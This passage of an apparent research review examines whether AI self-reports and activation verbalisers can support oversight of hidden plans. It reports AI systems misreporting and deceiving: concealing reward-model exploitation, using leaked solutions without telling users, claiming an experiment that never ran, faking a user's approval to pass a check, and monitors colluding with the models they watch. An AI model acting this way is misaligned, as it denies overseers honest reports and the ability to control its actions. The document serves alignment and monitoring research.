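Calling this self-monitoring is also questionable. Training changes the copy but not the original, so the copy describes an earlier version of itself. In two of the three tasks, the researchers also inserted the relevant activations into the copy's input, so it did not have to detect them in its own processing.

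### Putting activations into words

If researchers have to supply the activations anyway, they can train a separate model to read them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model had to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the trained model identified the word from the activations.

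Oracles can give correct answers for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader of it could. The question can also suggest an answer. If we ask whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" because it is plausible, whatever the activations contain.

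Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid questions and labelled answers. Their system has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. An activation verbaliser turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and a reconstructor turns the English back into an activation. The researchers train the two together to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

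FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. Their systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the verbaliser to write readable English, so the researchers first train it on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. A penalty then keeps its writing from drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

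The researchers tested the method on the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Adding this vector at the line break made "mouse" and "house" the most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time. This is close to what an overseer would want, because the plan was put into words before the model carried it out and then checked by intervention, but the verbaliser produced the description and Claude itself reported nothing.

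### Identifying and explaining

The verbaliser's descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations from text that doesn't exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes, which are more often right than details, and to check anything important with other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can score well on reconstruction by identifying a state, even if it wrongly explains what the state does. For example, a description might read "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

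They accept that editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed Claude's behaviour. They think the steering experiment confirmed the plan and that the reconstruction score could not have. They also point out that the advice to check descriptions by other means is hardest to follow for hidden aims and deception, where there is often no independent evidence.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that supports their main point. One system started from accurate summaries and another from deliberately false ones. After training, they reached almost the same reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3 per cent of the second system's claims about the text were false. Its summaries still usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have provided much of the information needed for reconstruction. Only 7.6 per cent of the first system's claims were true by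 the end, down from 21 per cent before it began training on reconstruction. The system for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64 per cent of its claims about themes supported by the text, though its reconstruction score was lower than either Qwen system's.

### When to prefer an outside reader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use a verbaliser instead of asking the model. First, a model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't reached at the time, whereas the verbaliser receives only one activation from one moment. Second, the model may answer dishonestly. The first reason is particularly strong for plans, because a model can easily work out afterwards what it must have been planning.

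Researchers audited two similar models that had been trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter got a Llama version to describe 16 of 52 such biases, but it never stated the aim behind them. In a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a verbaliser revealed that the model internally linked its habits to exploiting these biases. A verbaliser trained on a later layer of the Haiku model missed this link. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison between the two audits.

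The model's own words can also be better evidence than the verbaliser's descriptions. In a test in which Claude could have blackmailed an engineer, it wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbaliser detected such a suspicion. The researchers had the verbaliser describe only 50 tokens from each long response, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. This sampling could also have missed a plan that was active only briefly.

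A verbaliser is therefore most useful when overseers know which moment matters, or have reason to think the model would conceal the answer. Asking the model itself takes fewer resources and covers more of its work. If the two disagree, overseers should not assume either is right, since both are language models that can confabulate.

### Plans without a known answer

Researchers know Macbeth's weights because they chose them, and they know which word they injected into a model's activations. But they usually have no record of what a coding agent intended before it left a failed test out of its summary, so they can't tell the agent which report would have been correct.

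Researchers could use interpretability methods to find some plans and use those as training examples, but the model would then learn the methods' mistakes. Ma and Rui's probes found the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen and Llama models that apparently didn't use it there. A model trained on labels from such probes would learn to report plans it didn't have. Labels confirmed by intervention would be more reliable, but they are slow to produce and mostly concern single words.

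Methods that need no correct answers use another training signal instead. OpenAI's judge looks for evidence in the transcript, so it could not determine whether a model had privately settled on "rabbit" or "habit". Autoencoders rely on reconstruction. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained an adapter to keep a model's activations, while it describes itself, close to those that its fine-tuning data produces. The adapter detected all seven hidden behaviours without needing a description of them. But it needs the data that taught the behaviour, and no such data exists for a plan the model has just formed.

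A model trained to report on itself where the answers are known might also report accurately where they aren't, and there is some evidence for this. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual errors, and the models became more likely to confess hidden objectives, even under pressure to conceal them. However, researchers had given the models these objectives. The adapter's weaker results on behaviours that weren't planted suggest that a method's success with planted examples may overstate how well it works on natural ones.

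A convincing test would be to train a model to report planted weights and injected words, then ask it about plans it formed itself, such as the rhyme in the carrot couplet. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break should change the report. The model should also report no plan when it is improvising, and should report its own plans more accurately than a near-identical model trained on the same reports can. Passing would be good evidence of monitoring even if the training had created the ability.

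Researchers would still not know whether the model could report a plan to hide a mistake, which training may have discouraged it from admitting. They could work up to such plans gradually, for example by training the model to report planned words and testing it on planned tool choices, then training it on tool choices and testing it on planted plans to conceal something. If accuracy fell at each step, they would have good reason to distrust reports about anything further from the training examples.

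## What reports would have to achieve to support oversight

Harmful plans are presumably rare in ordinary use, so a test in which half the trials contain something to report can make a model's reports look far more useful than they would be to an overseer. A hypothetical coding agent might carry out 100,000 tasks and form a harmful plan, such as hiding a failed test, in 100 of them. When asked, it reports 20 per cent of these plans, roughly the rate at which Claude detected injected concepts, and falsely reports a plan on 1 per cent of the other tasks.

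The agent's overseers miss 80 harmful plans and get 20 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only one alarm in 51 is true. They learn even less when the agent reports nothing, because the chance that a given task involves a harmful plan falls only from 0.10 per cent before they ask to 0.08 per cent.

### Rare plans and false alarms

Let p be the share of tasks with a harmful plan, s the share of those plans that the agent reports, and f the share of harmless tasks on which it reports one anyway. Then:

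share of alarms that are true = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The table varies the hypothetical figures for 100,000 tasks.

| Harmful plans | Plans reported | False-report rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 999 | 2.0% | 80 |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 16.7% | 80 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.01% | 20 | 10 | 66.7% | 80 |
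| 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 200 | 990 | 16.8% | 800 |
| 10 | 20% | 1% | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 8 |

Cutting the false-report rate makes each alarm more likely to be correct but doesn't uncover any more plans. Raising the share of plans reported from 20 to 90 per cent uncovers 70 more plans, but more than nine in ten alarms are still false.

The last row may be the most realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's own staff's use of Fable 5.1 found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. In one case, the model got past a check that required the user's approval by quoting an approval the user had never written. The monitoring may have missed other cases, so the true rate could be higher.

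Experiments on self-report are too small to measure false-report rates this low. Claude raised no false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 100 independent trials is still about 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The hypothetical overseers would then get about 3,000 false alarms alongside their 20 true ones.

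As a rule of thumb, showing that an error rate is below f takes about 3/f trials without an error. That means about 3,000 trials for a rate below 0.1 per cent and about 30,000 for one below 0.01 per cent. Likewise, to show that an agent misses no more than 1 per cent of harmful plans, researchers would need about 300 known harmful plans and a correct report of every one.

### Why averages can mislead

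These calculations assume that the agent is equally likely to miss any harmful plan. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives a reason to doubt this. When one AI system monitors another, the monitor's failures may be concentrated in the episodes where the other system behaves maliciously, because that system subverts the monitor or the two collude. The worry seems at least as strong when a model reports on itself. On a test with 990 harmless plans and 10 harmful ones, a model that reports all the harmless plans and none of the harmful ones scores 99 per cent.

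Most tests contain no harmful plans. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used common English words, which is sensible for research on mechanisms. Its authors think such work could help overseers check whether a model has detected an intervention on its activations. But a model that can report a word like "bread" may still fail to report a plan to sabotage a test. Anthropic raises a similar concern about probes, which may work on artificial examples but fail on text the model produces itself.

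### Ability and disposition

To report a plan, a model must have access to the relevant information and must also be disposed to disclose it. If a is the share of harmful plans it could report, and d is the share of those that it does report when asked, then:

s = a × d

Suppose one model can report 25 per cent of its harmful plans and discloses 80 per cent of those, while another can report 80 per cent and discloses 25 per cent of those. Both disclose 20 per cent of their harmful plans, so they would get the same score on a test that measures disclosure. If training made both models disclose every harmful plan they can report, the first would disclose 25 per cent and the second 80 per cent.

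In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse requests did better. Reluctance may therefore cause a model without that training to score below its ability.

In other cases, a model has the information and doesn't volunteer it. Anthropic gave Claude coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. It had found the solution by opening files, so a lack of access to its own activations can hardly explain why it didn't tell the user.

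A model's disposition can also change with its instructions. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert false claims when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told it to. It recognised in its chain of thought that the claims were false, but complied partly because it judged that they would do little harm. A disclosure rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

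A model's reports may also depend on their expected audience. When Anthropic interviewed unfinished versions of Mythos 5.1, one said it would hedge criticism of the company more because "the audience is also the trainer". This self-report may itself be wrong, but researchers could test it by varying what they tell the model about who will read its answers.

Better self-monitoring could also make a model better at concealing its plans.

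### How much to rely on a report

An alarm that only prompts a person to review a task can be useful even if it is quite unreliable. The hypothetical overseers would have to review 51 flagged tasks to find one harmful plan, compared with about 1,000 tasks picked at random. That is worthwhile if a review takes five minutes, as long as nobody assumes the unflagged tasks are safe.

Weak signals can be useful when someone follows them up. Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on three models that would sabotage their users' work. Its automated auditor identified only one of them. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. Self-reports could also help people choose which transcripts to read, although the scores in this test were not self-reports.

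Auditors can also use a report as a hypothesis to test, but it then has to be specific, and right often enough to justify the time spent on false leads. Shenoy and colleagues designed their adapter for this kind of work. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual errors. They expect interrogation, the systematic questioning of a model about its knowledge and objectives, to become a more formal part of audits. They think its main weakness is that auditors may not be able to trust the answers.

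Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't remove that weakness. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that when an adapter like Shenoy's missed a behaviour, it consistently reported a wrong one, so an auditor who treated repeated answers as confirmation would have become more confident in a mistake. Their method roughly halved the rate of false reports.

Even accurate self-reports may not help an auditor. Anthropic compared 13 sets of tools for an automated auditor and found that tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to improve the audit. The auditor might underuse a tool, fail to separate useful evidence from irrelevant output, or fail to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. Researchers should therefore measure both how often self-reports are true and whether audits with them find more than audits without them.

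A report can be stronger evidence if a probe agrees with it. Suppose a probe makes errors at the same rates as the hypothetical agent, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. Both will flag 4 harmful tasks and about 10 harmless ones, so 29 per cent of the tasks they both flag will be harmful, compared with 2 per cent of the tasks flagged by either alone. If overseers instead review every task that at least one of them flags, they will find 36 harmful plans and about 2,000 false alarms. But the agent and the probe might both respond to the same cue, such as the word "delete" in the task. If they always flagged the same tasks, their agreement would add no information. Researchers would have to test both on tasks with known plans and measure how much their errors overlap.

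Using a report as the only evidence of safety is much more demanding, because the overseer then has to trust that a model that reports no harmful plan doesn't have one. For the lack of such a report to cut the risk on a task to a tenth of what it was, the hypothetical agent would have to report about 90 per cent of its harmful plans. Overseers would also need evidence that this rate holds for plans unlike those in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment evaluations doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies when a model reports no harmful plans.

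### Self-reports in developers' assessments

Anthropic relies on self-reports most openly when it assesses its models' welfare, where outside evidence is scarce. It used another Claude model to interview Mythos 5.1 about the latter's circumstances, with about 25 interviews for each of 41 questions. Of Mythos 5.1's responses, 89.8 per cent included the claim that its reports were unreliable because it lacked strong introspective abilities, and 93.9 per cent included the claim that it might be answering positively only because of its training.

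Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned the second of these doubts from discussions of the problem in its training data, and doesn't think it comes from advanced self-awareness. If so, the doubt could be justified without being based on anything the model detected about itself. Mythos 5.1's views were also highly consistent across interviews, but a model that has learned a mistaken answer can repeat it just as consistently.

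Earlier in 2026, Anthropic listed self-reports and emotion probes among its methods for assessing Claude Mythos Preview. Outputs from Mythos 5, the next model in that line, repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check the model's self-reports against evidence of its internal states. Such checks are worthwhile whether or not the requests reflected any insight.

To assess alignment, Anthropic mainly uses behavioural tests, reviews of training and monitoring of real use. It also uses a verbaliser, a system that describes a model's activations in English, and compares these descriptions with what the model writes at the same point. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively" about a strategy for a browser game. The verbaliser described the model as inventing an experiment. The session had no tools for running code, so Anthropic had independent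 proof that the claim was false, but only the verbaliser indicated that the model knew this.

Other findings lack such proof. In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the verbaliser's output indicated that it had already decided to. In others, it gave introspective answers that the verbaliser's output described as rehearsed. Most of the transcripts came from a set already flagged as concerning, so the findings don't show how common these patterns are. Anthropic treats the patterns as behaviours for people to review and doesn't consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

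Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal company discussions and had it review a draft of the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1. The review described the draft as accurate but listed several omissions. Anthropic published the review with its replies and calls the exercise an experimental source of additional assurance. Relying on such a review is safer than relying on a model's report of its own plans, because people can check the draft against the same records.

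OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment besides reading that text. Self-reports could be one of them, but only if they are accurate even when the chain of thought is not.

### The hopeful and the sceptical view

OpenAI is hopeful about trained confessions, which remained effective even when the model had written no chain of thought before its main answer. It presents them as one layer among several, useful for monitoring and diagnosis. Lindsey is more tentatively hopeful. He calls the ability he found highly unreliable, but thinks it may improve as models do, and that grounded answers could make models' behaviour more transparent.

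Latent plans give less reason for hope, because a model can falsely write "I had no plan" as easily as it can tell the truth, and a judge that has only the transcript can't show that the statement is false.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not enough to show that language models monitor their own processing, though they think training could probably teach models to distinguish an altered activation from an altered prompt. They also point out that a language model's internal computations are fully observable, unlike a person's, so researchers can realistically ask for evidence about the mechanism.

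Much of this disagreement doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which transcripts to read. Measured error rates are enough for that purpose, even if the model produces its reports by rereading its own work. The sceptics' demand matters more when an overseer wants to take the lack of a reported plan as evidence that there is no plan. A model that reports only what it can find in the transcript won't report a plan that doesn't appear there, however well it did on tests where the evidence was visible. An overseer who doesn't know how the model produces its reports can't predict when they will fail.

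### A combined test

The accountant sentence can illustrate how researchers might combine the necessary controls. In this hypothetical experiment, they give a model the words "Someone who handles financial records is". They first suppress its representation of "accountant" to confirm that this representation causes the model to write "an" and then the noun, rather than merely predicting the noun.

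A model computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so the plan won't vary unless the researchers intervene. On half the trials, they replace the representation of "accountant" at the word "is" with one of "bookkeeper". They check in separate runs that this makes the model write "a bookkeeper". Someone who sees only the text can't tell which trials the researchers changed.

Before the model writes the article, the researchers stop the intervention and ask which noun it has chosen. The model can't infer the answer from the finished sentence, because it hasn't written it yet. Because the intervention has ended, it can't push "bookkeeper" directly into the reply. But it might still have changed how the model understood the sentence, and the model could then work out a new noun when asked. To check for this, the researchers ask in other runs which of several nouns best fits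 the description. If the intervention changes those answers as well, a changed report is poor evidence that the model consulted its plan.

A second observer shows how much anyone could infer from the text alone. It should be a nearly identical model, trained on the same examples but without access to the first model's activations. In 200 trials, half of them altered, an observer that always answers "accountant" will be right 100 times. If the first model is right 160 times, neither general knowledge nor the similarity between the two models can explain the 60 additional correct answers.

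The first model might still be naming whichever concept is most prominent in its activations, planned or not. The researchers therefore add a prompt-only control, modelled on the one that Singh and colleagues used. They leave the activations alone and begin the prompt with a remark such as "You are obsessed with bookkeepers". They keep only the trials in which a further intervention confirms that the model still plans to write "accountant". The three conditions separate these ways of answering:

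| How the model answers | Nothing changed | Plan replaced | Prompt changed, same plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the noun from the sentence | accountant | accountant | accountant |
| Names the most prominent concept | accountant | bookkeeper | bookkeeper |
| Reports its plan | accountant | bookkeeper | accountant |

The model may also guess, or name a noun out of habit when it has no plan. The researchers therefore include trials in which they have suppressed every planned noun they could find, and accept "none yet" as the right answer. They also let the model decline to report. It loses 10 points for a wrong report, 2 for declining and none for a right report, so it should decline whenever it is less than 80 per cent sure. If the researchers raise the penalty for declining to 6 points, it should decline only when it is less than 40 per cent sure. A model that declines equally often under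 both penalties is probably following a habit. On some trials the model must report, as in the animal experiments, so that the researchers can test whether it is more accurate when it chooses to.

Finally, the researchers test the model on tasks with nouns and sentence types that weren't in its training, and later on tasks involving rhymes and choices of software tool. This rules out memorised answers. They should also alter some plans by a different method, in case the model has learned to recognise traces of the usual intervention.

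Tests would need many more than 200 trials to set a useful upper limit on the rate of false reports. Even if a model had no plan in any of 300 trials and never claimed one, its false-report rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, the rate that produced 999 false alarms for the hypothetical overseers.
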